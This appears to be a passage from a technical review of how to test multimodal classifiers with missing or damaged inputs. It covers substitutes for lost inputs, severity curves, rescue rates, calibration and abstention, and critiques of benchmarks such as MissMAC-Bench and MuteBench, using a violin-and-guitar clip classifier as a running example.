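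A picture borrowed from another clip is a familiar kind of input, but it can be misleading. When violins and guitars are equally common, a random replacement shows the right instrument half the time, so the tester should score matching and mismatching replacements separately. Sui and colleagues used shuffled images as a check on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Their model answered 50.8% correctly with the right image, 39.9% with an image from another question and 38.9% with the null image, while a text-only baseline reached 47.2%. On average, the null image did about as much harm as a wrong one, so testers can't assume that a placeholder is neutral.

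A generator can produce a plausible picture from the soundtrack, but its only information about the clip comes from the sound. If it misidentifies a plucked violin as a guitar, it produces a picture of a guitar, and the classifier receives two inputs that both point to the wrong label. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also warns that elaborate substitutes can introduce artefacts.

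How much the handling of missing inputs matters depends on the data. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) predicted which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. He used the same network design with five ways of handling missing tests: substituting the mean, averaging over twenty plausible values, substituting a learned placeholder, leaving the input out, and substituting the mean with a flag. The AUC was between 0.881 and 0.897 for all five, compared with 0.907 to 0.916 with complete records, and the differences between the five were within the margin of error.

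Less reassuringly, Kamalov found that 12% to 23% of the credit for a prediction went to tests that the patient had never had. He measured this with Shapley values, which divide the credit among the inputs. The flagged version had the lowest share. These percentages depend on the reference input used in the calculation. When he used the training mean as the reference, the share for mean filling dropped to zero because the filled-in value was identical to the reference.

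His inputs were summary measurements such as brain volumes and test scores, for which the mean is an ordinary value. The similar AUCs are therefore weak evidence about raw video, where black or grey frames are far from ordinary. It is safest to test with the substitute that the deployed system will send, and to repeat the test with at least one other. If the gap changes a lot between substitutes, part of it comes from the substitute.

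### How much the missing input matters to one prediction

The gaps are averages over a test set, but the effect of losing the picture may vary widely from clip to clip. When the test clips are complete, a tester can measure the effect on each clip by restoring the picture and comparing the two predictions. Kamalov made this comparison and found that restoring a brain scan for amyloid protein changed the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on the treatment. Restoring a genetic test changed it that much in only 3% to 10% of cases.

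When a classifier in use loses a picture, nobody can restore it to measure its effect on the prediction. *Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* introduces PRIMO, a model that estimates this effect by sampling possible values of the missing input. PRIMO represents whatever in the picture matters for the label as a short list of numbers, z, called a latent variable, and doesn't try to reconstruct the picture itself.

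PRIMO learns from clips with and without pictures. During training it sees the label, and it learns which values of z would help to predict that label. It also learns to guess the likely values of z without the label, from both inputs where it has them and from the sound alone where it doesn't. When the picture is missing at test time, PRIMO takes these steps:

1. It draws many values of z from those that the sound makes likely.
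2. It computes a probability for every label from the sound and each z.
3. It averages these probabilities to make its prediction.
4. It measures how far each sample's probabilities lie from that average.

PRIMO's impact score, V, is the average distance between each sample's prediction and the average prediction. Distance is measured by total variation, which for two labels is the difference in the probability of either one. Suppose the probability of violin is 0.9 in half the samples and 0.1 in the other half. The average is 0.5 and every sample is 0.4 from it, so V = 0.4. If the probability is 0.5 in every sample, the average prediction is the same but V = 0. The classifier is equally unsure in both cases, but seeing the picture would probably resolve the uncertainty only in the first.

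A synthetic dataset allows a check against known answers. Each example has two numbers, and the label depends on whether their signs match. The data contain no cluster in which both numbers are positive, so a positive first number nearly always determines the label, while with a negative one the label depends on the second number. When the second number was missing, V correctly rose much more for examples with a negative first number. On AV-MNIST, a dataset of written and spoken digits, the mean of V was 0.57 without the image and 0.37 without the audio.

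The score describes PRIMO's own predictions, so it can't diagnose another classifier that has already been trained. PRIMO was also slightly less accurate on AV-MNIST than the models it was compared with, scoring 37.6% from audio alone against 40.4% for the unimodal baseline, and about 68% from both inputs against 71%. Outside synthetic data, nobody knows the true impact of a missing input on a single example if that input can't be recovered, and the paper calls checking such estimates an open problem.

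### Which faults to include

A classifier trained with blank pictures has an advantage in a test with blank pictures. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to papers that use the same missing rates or masks in training and testing, because real faults are unpredictable. Their benchmark for recognising emotion from text, sound and video, *MissMAC-Bench*, requires that training assume nothing about which inputs will later be missing and that one trained model handle every condition.

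Statisticians whom Kamalov cites take the opposite view, that a model should train on the kind of incomplete data it will meet. The disagreement is about which faults the tester can foresee. A camera that stops sending frames is a predictable fault, so developers have good reason to train for it, but a spider on the lens is harder to plan for. A useful test therefore includes both predictable and unexpected faults, reports their results separately, and withholds at least one kind of fault from the developers.

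Papers also differ in how many examples they damage. Lin and colleagues distinguish a fixed protocol, which removes the same input from every example, from a random one, which removes different inputs from different examples. Random removal resembles ordinary use, but it dilutes the effect. If the picture is missing from 30% of clips, the example classifier's accuracy is

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 78 = 86.4

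and the 12-point gap has shrunk to 3.6. At other missing rates the accuracy lies on a straight line between 90 and 78. Such a line may look like graceful degradation, but any classifier tested in this way would produce one, since it only mixes two scores in different proportions.

The missing rates need a definition. One measure in *MissMAC-Bench* is the share of all inputs in the dataset that are missing. Another is the probability that each input of an example is missing, corrected so that no example loses every input. With two inputs and a probability of 0.5, a quarter of examples would keep both inputs, half would lose one and a quarter would lose both. If the last group is excluded, two thirds of the remaining examples are missing one input, so a 50% rate by this measure means that a third of all inputs are missing.

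Random removal also assumes that faults are equally likely in every clip. In Kamalov's data, whether a patient had certain tests depended on the study phase, the site and the patient's consent. Similarly, cameras may fail more often at dark, loud concerts, where guitars are more common than violins. If faults are correlated with labels, the test should reproduce that correlation, because the classifier might otherwise perform better or worse in use than in the test.

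The test should also make each input fail in turn. A classifier that relies on sound will barely react when the picture disappears, so removing only the picture would make it look robust. Sui and colleagues therefore repeated part of their study with the text missing, and again the model trained on both inputs did worse than a baseline trained on the surviving one. Testing the clip classifier this way requires training three models (on both inputs, on picture alone and on sound alone) and comparing five scores. The number of combinations grows quickly with more inputs. Kamalov tested all fifteen ways of removing one or more of four costly tests, and the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* includes all eight combinations of intact and replaced inputs for three modalities.

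### Severity curves: slopes and cliffs

A severity curve shows how a classifier's accuracy changes as a fault grows worse. To produce one, the tester damages one input in every clip by the same amount, measures accuracy, and repeats this at several levels of damage. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) erase between 0% and 100% of each stream in *Senti-iFusion*, a system that recognises sentiment from text, sound and video. They replace lost sound and video with zeros, and lost text with a marker for an unknown word.

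Suppose two clip classifiers give these accuracies as more of the video frames are damaged:

| Frames damaged | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 82 | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| Classifier B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 78 | 85 | 72 |

The averages are equal, but A declines steadily, while B drops by 18 points between 60% and 80% damage. B is less accurate with a badly damaged picture than with a completely ruined one. The remains of the picture evidently mislead it, so switching the camera off at that level of damage would raise its accuracy by 6 points. A test that used only intact and fully removed pictures would miss this.

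To tell a cliff from a slope, the tester can compare the largest drop between neighbouring damage levels with the average drop. For B, these are 18 and 2.4 points. The tester can then add levels between the two where the largest drop occurs. If B loses nearly all of the 18 points between 70% and 72% damage, it has a cliff, whereas an even decline from 60% to 80% would be a steep slope.

The scale used for noise also affects the shape of the degradation curve. Each 10-decibel increase multiplies the noise power by ten, so a decline that looks gradual in decibels can look abrupt in units of power. The tester should choose the unit before the test, preferably one that the deployed system can measure, since the system may need to act on the reading.

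The accuracy curve can be smooth even when individual predictions change abruptly. A clip's label is right until the damage reaches some level, and then it is wrong. The curve slopes gradually if the clips fail at widely different levels of damage, and drops sharply if most of them fail at about the same level.

Lin and colleagues summarise results across conditions with the mean score, which they call competence, and the standard deviation, which they call resilience. In the example, the standard deviation is 3.4 points for A and 7.3 for B, which reflects the difference between them but doesn't show where the drop occurs. The standard deviation can also make a poor model look good, since a classifier that scored 60% at every level would have a standard deviation of zero.

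Whether the average or the worst score matters more depends on how the classifier will be used. If the camera works 99% of the time, the example classifier's expected accuracy is 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 78 = 89.9%, which may be all the owner of a music archive needs to know. A hospital would want to know about the worst condition even if it is rare. But the lowest of many scores is partly the result of bad luck, so the tester should measure the worst condition again on new clips before reporting its score.

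### Counting rescues

The rescue rate measures how often the full system gives the right label when one modality alone gives the wrong one. Unlike accuracy under a fault, it excludes clips that the damaged input could still classify correctly without help.

Suppose a tester blurs the picture in 1,000 clips, and a picture-only model then mislabels 400 of them. If the full system labels 280 of those 400 correctly, its rescue rate is 70%. With only two labels, random guessing would rescue about 50%. The sound-only baseline might label 300 of the 400 correctly, or 75%. This can be lower than its overall accuracy of 84% because clips that are hard to identify by eye are often hard to identify by ear. The system's 70% is good because it is close to this baseline and well above chance.

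The tester should also count the clips that the picture-only model gets right but the full system gets wrong. If there are 30 of these among the 600 clips that the picture-only model got right, the net gain is 250 clips. Sui and colleagues report similar measures for editing a trained model to work better without images. On one dataset, the edit corrected 34.0% of the original errors but introduced errors in 5.1% of the originally correct predictions. Because these percentages have different bases, a model that was right on 800 of 1,000 examples would have 68 corrections and 41 new errors, a net gain of only 27.

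The rescue rate is less precise than accuracy because it uses only part of the test set. The shortage of data becomes severe when a tester wants to study clips on which both inputs fail.

### Confidence and the option to decline

A system can also fail safely by declining to answer, if its confidence falls when it loses evidence. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) observes that the missing-modality methods it reviews were tested for loss of accuracy but not for whether confidence stays calibrated. If the example classifier remained 90% confident on average after its accuracy fell to 78%, its users would have no warning that 22% of its answers were now wrong.

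The simplest check compares average confidence with accuracy. A finer check groups predictions by confidence and makes the same comparison within each group. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, penalises both inaccuracy and misplaced confidence. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. Kamalov reports both measures with inputs missing, and his slopes of 0.90 to 1.00 indicate little overconfidence. These figures are averages over fifteen combinations of missing tests. Because overconfidence under one fault can cancel underconfidence under another, a tester should also look at each fault separately.

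Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. To set the cut-off, the tester takes clips with known labels and records the probability that the classifier gives to each right label. The cut-off is the value that 95% of these probabilities meet or exceed, with a small correction for the number of clips. For a new clip, the system lists every label whose probability is at or above the cut-off. If the list contains both violin and guitar, the system has in effect abstained.

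The guarantee holds only if the new clips resemble those used to set the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.30 on intact clips but should be 0.10 when the camera is dead, a system that still uses 0.30 will leave out the right label too often. For models that predict a number, *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) addresses this by removing the same input from the calibration examples as from the test examples. This makes the predicted ranges reliable again, but wider. Each pattern of missing inputs needs its own calibration data.

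When a classifier abstains below a confidence threshold, both the number of clips it answers and the number it gets right matter, because a classifier that declined every clip would never be wrong. Suppose the camera has failed and the classifier would get 780 of 1,000 clips right if it answered them all. If it abstains on 200, including 130 it would have labelled wrongly, it answers 800 and gets 710 right, or 89%. For a fair comparison, the sound-only baseline should also abstain on the 200 clips it is least confident about.

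When nothing in the input identifies the label, abstaining is the only right answer. An explicit option to abstain, as in the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, is a stricter test than a confidence threshold because a model can lose marks both for guessing and for abstaining when the input is sufficient to identify the label.

### What can make the result misleading

If one input alone gives the label away, the test may show fault tolerance that the classifier would not have on other data. Sui and colleagues raise concerns like this about two of their datasets. In SNLI-VE, where a model judges whether a sentence fits an image, the wording of the sentence can hint at the answer. In Hateful Memes, the words of the meme also appear in the image, so the classifier can still see them when the text input is removed. They adjusted the data and ran further checks on other datasets. For the clip classifier,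 an on-screen caption that names the instrument would cause the same kind of problem. A baseline for each input shows how much of the task can be solved from that input alone, and looking at the clips shows whether the baseline relies on a giveaway such as a caption.

A failing classifier may also give every input the same label, which can be hard to detect from some scores. Suppose half the clips contain a violin, and after the camera fails the classifier labels every clip "violin". Its accuracy is 50%. Its F1 score for violins combines the share of violin labels that are right (50%) with the share of violins found (100%), which gives 66.7%. A cross-attention model that Sui and colleagues trained on SNLI-VE had an F1 score of 66.35% with the image missing. If the two labels in that test are about equally common, F1 alone can't show whether the model still distinguishes them.

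When one label is rare, high accuracy can also hide a classifier that gives every input the same answer. PRIMO used hospital data to predict whether patients had a diagnosis in the group of tumours, and its paper concludes that basic patient information is enough without the record of vital signs. The unimodal baseline scored 91.42%, with a spread of 0.00 over five runs. A model that answered "no" for everyone would also show no spread, and would reach that score if 8.6% of patients had such a diagnosis. The paper's conclusion is plausible because the basic information includes metastatic cancer, but accuracy doesn't establish it. Reporting the share of each label's cases that the classifier identifies correctly would show whether it gives everyone the same answer.

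When a method is tuned on the same fault it is tested on, a good result may not carry over to other faults. Sui and colleagues chose the settings of their edit on development examples with the image missing, and kept the test examples for the final evaluation. This is sound practice for a fault that is known in advance, but it doesn't show how the edited model would handle a noisy image. A comparison of methods is fair only if each had the same opportunity for tuning.

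With too few training runs, a lucky result can look like a real difference. A run's random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, and two seeds can give noticeably different models. Sui and colleagues report averages over three runs, then test their main comparisons with ten pairs of runs that share a seed. Their test reverses the sign of the difference in every possible combination of pairs and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one. Ten pairs allow 1,024 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With three pairs there are only eight combinations, so p can't fall below 0.25 however consistent the results are. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

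More seeds don't make up for a small test set, because every run is tested on the same examples. One of the datasets, of chest X-rays with reports, has 366 test examples, so at 80% accuracy the margin of error from the choice of examples is about 4 percentage points either way. Comparing two models on the same examples reduces the margin, since easy and hard examples affect both. Kamalov accounts for both sources of chance by resampling patients as well as training runs.

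### A test sheet for the picture-and-sound classifier

The number of clips needed depends on the gap the tester needs to detect. Suppose the sound-only baseline is right and the full model wrong on 12% of clips, and the reverse is true on 6%, which gives the 6-point gap in the example. With 2,000 clips, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 1.8 points, so the tester could distinguish this gap from a tolerable one of 3 points.

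The limits below are examples, and the right ones depend on the consequences of a wrong label. The tester should write the limits down before seeing any results, because almost any classifier can pass if they can be changed afterward. The classifier that scored 90, 84 and 78 would fail the test with the camera removed.

| Part of the test | Procedure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Test clips | 2,000 clips with equal numbers of each instrument, from recordings used nowhere else, plus 1,000 for setting thresholds | No captions or other giveaways in a sample checked by hand |
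| Models | Train on both inputs, on picture and on sound, with ten shared seeds | At least 88% accuracy on intact clips |
| Camera removed | Use the deployed substitute, then repeat with one other | 95% interval for the unimodal robustness gap lies wholly below 3 points |
| Microphone removed | Same procedure | Same criterion |
| Partial damage | Damage each input in steps of 10%, by lost frames or samples, blur and noise | Never more than 3 points below the survivor's baseline, and no single step above 5 points |
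| Unforeseen faults | Two faults for each input, chosen by someone outside the development team | No more than 5 points below the survivor's baseline |
| Rescue rate | Count clips that the damaged input alone gets wrong | At least 90% of the survivor's own success rate on those clips |
| Collapse | Measure the share of each instrument found, under every fault | No instrument more than 10 points below the survivor's baseline |
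| Calibration | Compare average confidence with accuracy, under every fault | Difference of at most 5 points |
| Abstention, one input lost | Set the threshold on the separate clips | Answers at least 70% of clips, with at least 92% of answers right |
| Abstention, both inputs lost | Keep the same threshold | Declines at least 95% of clips |

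## Experiments that remove one input

The simplest way to test whether a classifier can work with only one of its inputs is to remove the other. In *Robustness in Multimodal Learning under Train-Test Modality Mismatch*, McKinzie and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic study of models that receive different modalities in use than in training. They found weaknesses in common training methods and reported that two changes to training improved robustness by a factor of 1.5 to 4 on three datasets. Later experiments cover more architectures and allow a closer look at why performance drops.

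### Text-only models against full models without the image

Sui and colleagues trained nine models on each of three datasets. Three of the models combine a text encoder (RoBERTa) with an image encoder (ResNet-50). One joins the two embeddings, one uses a gate, and one uses cross-attention. Three more do the same with larger encoders. Two build on OpenCLIP, whose text and image encoders were pretrained to give similar embeddings to matching texts and images. The last adds a classifier to BLIP-2, a vision-language model. The datasets are Hateful Memes; SNLI-VE, where the task is to judge whether a sentence fits a photograph; and IU-XRay, which pairs chest X-rays with radiologists' reports.

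In 26 of the 27 pairings, the full model with both inputs had the highest F1 score, followed by the text-only model and then the full model without its image. In the remaining pairing, the full model with both inputs and the text-only model tied for first. So in every pairing, switching to a backup text-only model when the image was missing would have worked better than running the full model without it.

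The missing-modality gap averaged 4.74 F1 points and ranged from 0.08 to 20.29. Five pairings with gaps above 11 points account for more than half of the total, and the median gap was 3.45. Averaging the nine models on each dataset, and splitting the gap with the text-only baseline, gives:

| Dataset | Full model, both inputs | Text-only model | Full model, no image | Lost information | Unused text |
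|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 67.9 | 67.4 | 65.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| IU-XRay | 81.8 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| SNLI-VE | 80.5 | 78.3 | 71.4 | 2.2 | 6.9 |

Over all 27 pairings, the average loss was 4.74 points, of which 3.31 (about 70%) came from the full models' failure to use text that a text-only model could use. Most of those 3.31 points come from SNLI-VE, though, and on IU-XRay this failure accounts for about half of the loss.

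The Hateful Memes results are weak evidence on whether one input can make up for the loss of the other. If half the memes are hateful, a classifier that labels every meme hateful has an F1 of 66.7, and all nine full models scored between 66.9 and 69.5 with both inputs. They may have learned so little that removing the image could not lower their scores much. In five pairings, all on this dataset, the shortfall against the text-only model was smaller than the standard deviation between training runs.

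Sui and colleagues associate larger gaps with designs that mix the modalities more explicitly. The models with smaller encoders fit this pattern, with average gaps of 12.0 points for cross-attention, 6.5 for joined embeddings and 5.8 for the gate. With the larger encoders, the averages were 2.8, 2.7 and 2.5, so the fusion design hardly mattered, and a cross-attention model had the smallest gap of all.

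The main tests remove only the image. For one architecture, cross-attention with the smaller encoders, Sui and colleagues also removed the text, and the order was the same on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Full model, both inputs | Image-only model | Full model, no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 68.8 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| IU-XRay | 84.6 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| SNLI-VE | 86.6 | 68.7 | 64.5 |

The image-only model for SNLI-VE probably learned nothing, since it can't tell whether a sentence fits a photograph without seeing the sentence. Its score of 68.74 had a spread of 0.00 over three runs. A model that answered "fits" for every pair would get the same result if 52.4% of the pairs were positive. If that is what happened, always answering "fits" also scores higher than the cross-attention model does without the image.

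### Rotated weights

Sui and colleagues looked for a trace of the problem in the weights. A layer of a network multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix, and it responds strongly to some directions in that list and barely to others. The directions with the strongest response span what mathematicians call a principal subspace. If the columns of V₁ are the k leading directions for a layer of the full model, and those of V₂ are the leading directions for the same layer of the text-only model, then the angles θ between the two subspaces satisfy

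cos θᵢ = the i-th singular value of V₁ᵀV₂

An average angle of 0° means both layers respond most to the same features, and 90° means their leading directions are perpendicular to each other. In the cross-attention model with the 20.29-point gap, one of the layers that link picture and text had turned by 16.0° and the final layer by only 1.95°.

Across the 27 pairings, the average angle in the layers that mix the modalities correlates with the missing-modality gap (r = 0.91 after rescaling within each model family). The correlations within the three larger families range from 0.86 to 0.93.

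The choice of dataset could produce this correlation without any causal link. SNLI-VE has 353,482 training examples, while Hateful Memes has 8,500 and IU-XRay has 2,928. Even with fewer passes through the data, training on SNLI-VE can involve 1.4 million examples, counting repeats, compared with 85,000 for Hateful Memes and 29,000 for IU-XRay. More training gives two models more opportunity to diverge, and SNLI-VE is also the dataset where the image matters most. The rescaling removes differences between model families but not between datasets, so computing the correlation within each dataset would be a better check.

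The rotation may also be harmless or even useful, because a layer that has learned to compare a sentence with a photograph has to respond to different features from one trained only on sentences. Some of the largest rotations on SNLI-VE, up to 19.3°, are in layers that process only the image, so they cannot explain the model's errors on text when there is no image.

Rotating a layer back tests more directly whether its rotation causes the gap. Sui and colleagues' repair method, Geodesic Unlearning, does this in one layer. On SNLI-VE, it raised the score without the image by 8.06 points in the cross-attention model with smaller encoders, so that layer's rotation probably contributes to the gap there. The score rose by only 0.35 points in the gated model, which had a gap of 14.83, and by 0.01 in BLIP-2, which had a gap of 11.08. In these two models, the cause either lies elsewhere or is spread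 over many layers.

### How one modality comes to dominate

Modality dominance is a possible explanation that starts earlier, during training. Suppose a clip classifier adds the log odds from its picture and sound branches. With two labels, the training signal reaching each branch is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the whole classifier gives to the right label. If the picture branch learns quickly and contributes log odds of 3 for the right label while the sound branch still contributes 0, then p = 0.953 and 1 − p = 0.047. A sound-only model at the same stage would have p = 0.5 and 1 − p = 0.5, so its training signal would be more than ten times as strong.

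The sound encoder then receives a strong training signal only from clips that the picture branch gets wrong, so the encoder stays under-trained even if the soundtrack is informative.

Lin and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of a dominant input. In *MissMAC-Bench* they compared 27 methods, nearly all of which followed the benchmark's rule against preparing for particular missing inputs. On CMU-MOSI, a set of video reviews of films, the methods' F1 scores ranged from 63.9 to 86.0 with text alone, using the standard text encoder, BERT, and from 25.1 to 58.0 with sound and video together. Every method scored higher with text alone than any method did without text.

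Without text, four methods scored exactly 42.3 and one scored 25.1. If about 58% of the reviews are negative and the F1 is weighted by class size, a classifier would score 42.3 by calling every review negative and 25.1 by calling every review positive. These methods were therefore apparently giving every clip the same label. Two of the five, NIAT and MissModal, are among those that Lin and colleagues single out as most robust when few modalities remain, so that ranking does not hold when text is missing.

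Text may dominate partly because it carries more information about sentiment, but the method also matters. All the methods received the same sound and video features, yet their accuracy without text differed. On IEMOCAP, which has six emotions, LNLN classified 51.5% of examples correctly from sound and video alone, and MM-Align 23.7%. MM-Align evidently left most of the useful information in those features unused.

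A stronger text encoder seems to make classifiers worse at coping without text. Lin and colleagues repeated some of the tests with DeBERTaV3-large, which has about four times as many parameters as BERT. On CMU-MOSI, nine methods improved when tested on text alone, and seven of these nine got worse on sound and video. TFR-Net's F1 score, for example, rose from 84.5 to 86.9 on text alone and fell from 58.0 to 29.5 on sound and video. The sound and video features were unchanged, so the difference must have come from training them alongside better text. Part of the drop may come from models switching from always giving one answer to always giving the other, which changes the F1 score without any loss of skill.

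The results of Sui and colleagues fit dominance less well. Text was the stronger input on all three of their datasets, so a model dominated by text should perform well without the image and badly without the text. On SNLI-VE, however, the cross-attention model scored 15.5 points below the text-only model when the image was missing, and 4.3 points below the image-only model when the text was missing. On Hateful Memes the gaps were 10.8 and 3.3 points. Only IU-XRay followed the expected pattern, with gaps of 1.0 and 1.7. The image-only models were weak, which limits how large the second gap could be, but this does not explain why the model fell 15 points short on SNLI-VE when it still had the stronger input. The model may have learned to use each input only in combination with the other.

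A difference in training supports the idea that joint training harms the encoders themselves. Training adjusted the smaller encoders, but the larger ones appear to have stayed fixed, since their published learning rates cover only the layers after them. Joint training cannot leave a fixed encoder under-trained, and the unused text averaged 2.1 points in the models with larger encoders, against 5.4 in the others. The comparison is rough because the two groups of models also differ in size and in how well they did with both inputs.

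Sui and colleagues also traced where wrong answers arise. At each stage of the network, they found the average position of each class and checked whether an example lay on the side of its own class or the other class. When the image was missing, examples that the joined-embedding model got wrong were on the wrong side more often than the rest, by 62 percentage points after the text encoder and 73 at the final layer. Much of the error therefore arises before fusion. This doesn't prove that joint training caused it, because some sentences are hard for any model and the text-only model might show a similar difference.

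Sui and colleagues tried to reduce dominance with OGM-GE, a method that slows down whichever modality is learning faster. In all nine pairings they tested, it lowered the score without the image and also the score with both inputs, so the method may have suited these models badly, whatever the cause of the gap.

A more decisive experiment would take the text encoder out of a jointly trained model, keep it fixed, and train a new classifier on its output alone. If the new classifier matched the text-only model, the fault would be in the layers after the encoder. If it did worse, joint training would have made the encoder worse at encoding text.

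### Whole channels lost, and gaps within a channel

The tests above each removed an entire input. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with losing stretches of every input, using nine physiological datasets and six models. In one condition, each channel is removed with a probability of 20% or 50%, but at least one always remains. In the other, every channel stays but loses blocks of time that add up to about 20% or 50% of its length.

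Many of the "modalities" in this benchmark are channels of the same kind of signal. An electrocardiogram (ECG) has twelve leads, which record the same heartbeat from different angles, and four of them can be calculated exactly from two others. In CirCor, a set of heart sounds, most of the channels are frequency bands of a single recording. A broken microphone would silence all of these bands at once, but the test removes them separately.

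The difference matters for the results. The table gives the average loss of AUC over the six models, calculated from their published scores at the 50% level:

| Dataset | Inputs that can go missing | Loss, half the inputs missing | Loss, half of each input missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR-UP | 30 motion-sensor channels | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| PTB-XL | 12 ECG leads | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| Chapman-Shaoxing | 12 ECG leads | 0.037 | 0.042 |
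| Sleep-EDF | 5 channels of different kinds | 0.067 | 0.028 |
| PPG-DaLiA | 9 wearable-sensor channels | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| WESAD | Skin conductance and pulse | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| MIMIC-IV | 4 streams of hospital data | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| Challenge-2012 | 42 intensive-care channels | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| CirCor | 64 sound bands and 14 patient details | 0.027 | 0.022 |

Losing whole inputs did more harm than gaps in the data on seven of the nine datasets. When the channels were all of one kind, the two faults did similar harm, as the theory predicts for redundant inputs. Any half of the leads carries most of the information in the other half. The difference was largest on MIMIC-IV and Challenge-2012, whose inputs overlap less. It is probably exaggerated on MIMIC-IV, because the gaps affect only time series and some of the inputs are images and text. WESAD is an exception, because the two faults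 did nearly equal harm even though its two signals are quite different.

The ranking of the models also depends on the fault. On HAR-UP at the 50% level, CLIMB, which encodes each channel separately, beat Maestro by 0.978 to 0.962 with channels missing, but Maestro led by 0.971 to 0.940 with gaps. On Challenge-2012, FuseMoE rose from fifth place with channels missing to first with gaps, although some training runs on that dataset were unstable. The top model differed between the two faults on four of the nine datasets, but on three of these the leading two were within 0.007 of each other. A model's rank under one fault therefore poorly predicts its rank under the other, though few of the changes in first place are convincing by themselves.

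Zheng and colleagues also compare architectures, sorting the models into three families: those that encode channels separately, one that splits each input's features into a shared and a specific part (ShaSpec), and "mixture-of-experts" models, which route inputs to a few of several specialised subnetworks. The mixture-of-experts family lost the most AUC in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and rate of missing channels. But their table of architectures lists MIRA, one of the two models in the first family, as a mixture-of-experts design, so the families are less distinct than they appear in the comparison.

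They also retrained one model from each family at a similar size, on PTB-XL and WESAD. With half the data missing, the mean AUC was 0.803 for ShaSpec, 0.737 for CLIMB and 0.699 for Flex-MoE, the mixture-of-experts model. Flex-MoE had the smallest average drop in AUC because it started lower. It dropped by 0.020, compared with 0.039 for ShaSpec and 0.046 for CLIMB. On PTB-XL alone it dropped the most, and its small average drop comes from WESAD, where it scored only 0.676 with complete inputs.

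The same confusion between a high score and a small loss affects Zheng and colleagues' results on model size. They report two rank correlations, both of which can be reproduced from the averages of the six models. The number of parameters has a correlation of −0.03 with the change in AUC when data go missing, and −0.60 with the AUC that remains. The second correlation is almost no evidence about fault tolerance, because the correlation between size and AUC on complete data is also −0.60. The larger models in this group were worse to begin with. With only six models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance more than one time in five, so neither figure supports a general claim about size.

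### When the faults are in the training data

The main MuteBench tests use the same faults in training and testing, so the scores may overstate how well each design would cope with a sudden failure after training on intact recordings.

One test comes closer to showing how models handle unexpected faults. Zheng and colleagues trained three models on PTB-XL, froze all but the final layer, fitted that layer to intact Chapman-Shaoxing recordings, and only then introduced faults. Removing half the leads lowered the score by 0.033 for CLIMB, 0.014 for ShaSpec and 0.070 for Flex-MoE. When the models had trained directly on damaged Chapman-Shaoxing recordings, the drops were 0.014, 0.006 and 0.046, respectively. Unfamiliar faults would be expected to cause larger drops, but moving a frozen network to a new dataset could also have contributed.

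*Resilient Vision-Tabular Multimodal Learning under Modality Missingness* (Caruso, Guarrasi and Soda, 2026) tests inputs missing during training separately from inputs missing at test time. Its models detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia, from a chest X-ray and ten items of clinical information, using 62,071 pairs. In one series of tests, up to 75% of the training patients lack one input and every test patient has both. In the other, the models train on complete pairs and one input is missing for up to 100% of test patients. At 100%, comparing the model with one trained only on the remaining input gives the unimodal robustness gap.

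Their own model uses a mask to exclude a missing input from the attention calculation, so that it neither sends nor receives information. During training, they also remove one of the two inputs at random from 30% of the patients who have both. In their tests, this model did best at every level of missing data, and its performance stayed stable when 75% of training patients lacked an input.

Two simpler designs failed in the first series. One, which replaces missing features with zeros, failed when clinical information became scarce in training. The other, which takes the larger of the two inputs' values for each feature, failed when X-rays became scarce. Caruso and colleagues attribute the second failure to over-reliance on the image, which would be a case of modality dominance.

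The comparison favours the proposed model because it combines the inputs with a transformer, while the rival designs use a small three-layer network. Some of its advantage may therefore come from better fusion in general. A further test of zero replacement inside the proposed architecture partly addresses this.

The score could also hide a serious drop in performance. Caruso and colleagues average the AUC over the 14 findings, weighting each by how common it is, and at least a third of the weight falls on "no finding". A collapsed lung, present in 1% of patients, barely affects the average. If losing the X-ray made the model miss collapsed lungs, the curve could still look almost flat.

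### An absent input and a wrong one

Removal experiments test whether a classifier can work from the remaining input alone. They don't test whether that input can make up for one that is present but wrong. Two classifiers that perform equally well when an input is missing may perform very differently when it is wrong.

Suppose two classifiers label video clips by adding the log odds from the sound and the picture, and for one clip the sound contributes +2 for violin in both. With the picture removed, each gives violin a probability of 88%. Now suppose the picture is smeared and looks more like a guitar. In the first classifier it contributes −1, so the total is +1 and the label stays violin. In the second, which gives pictures more weight, it contributes −3 and the label changes to guitar. Removing the picture sets its contribution to zero in both classifiers, so a test that removes it can't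 tell them apart.

Sui and colleagues came closer to this situation when they shuffled the images in A-OKVQA, which on average did about as much harm as giving no image. But that average covers one model on one dataset, and the harm depends on how strongly the wrong picture points to a wrong answer.

Removing an input also makes the classifier's task easier when the system receives a record of what is missing. Zheng and colleagues supply a mask that marks each absent channel and each gap, and the model of Caruso and colleagues uses such a mask to exclude the missing input. Both systems would treat a damaged camera that still sends frames as present, and the classifier would have to detect the unreliable picture without the mask's help.

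## Experiments that damage one input by degrees

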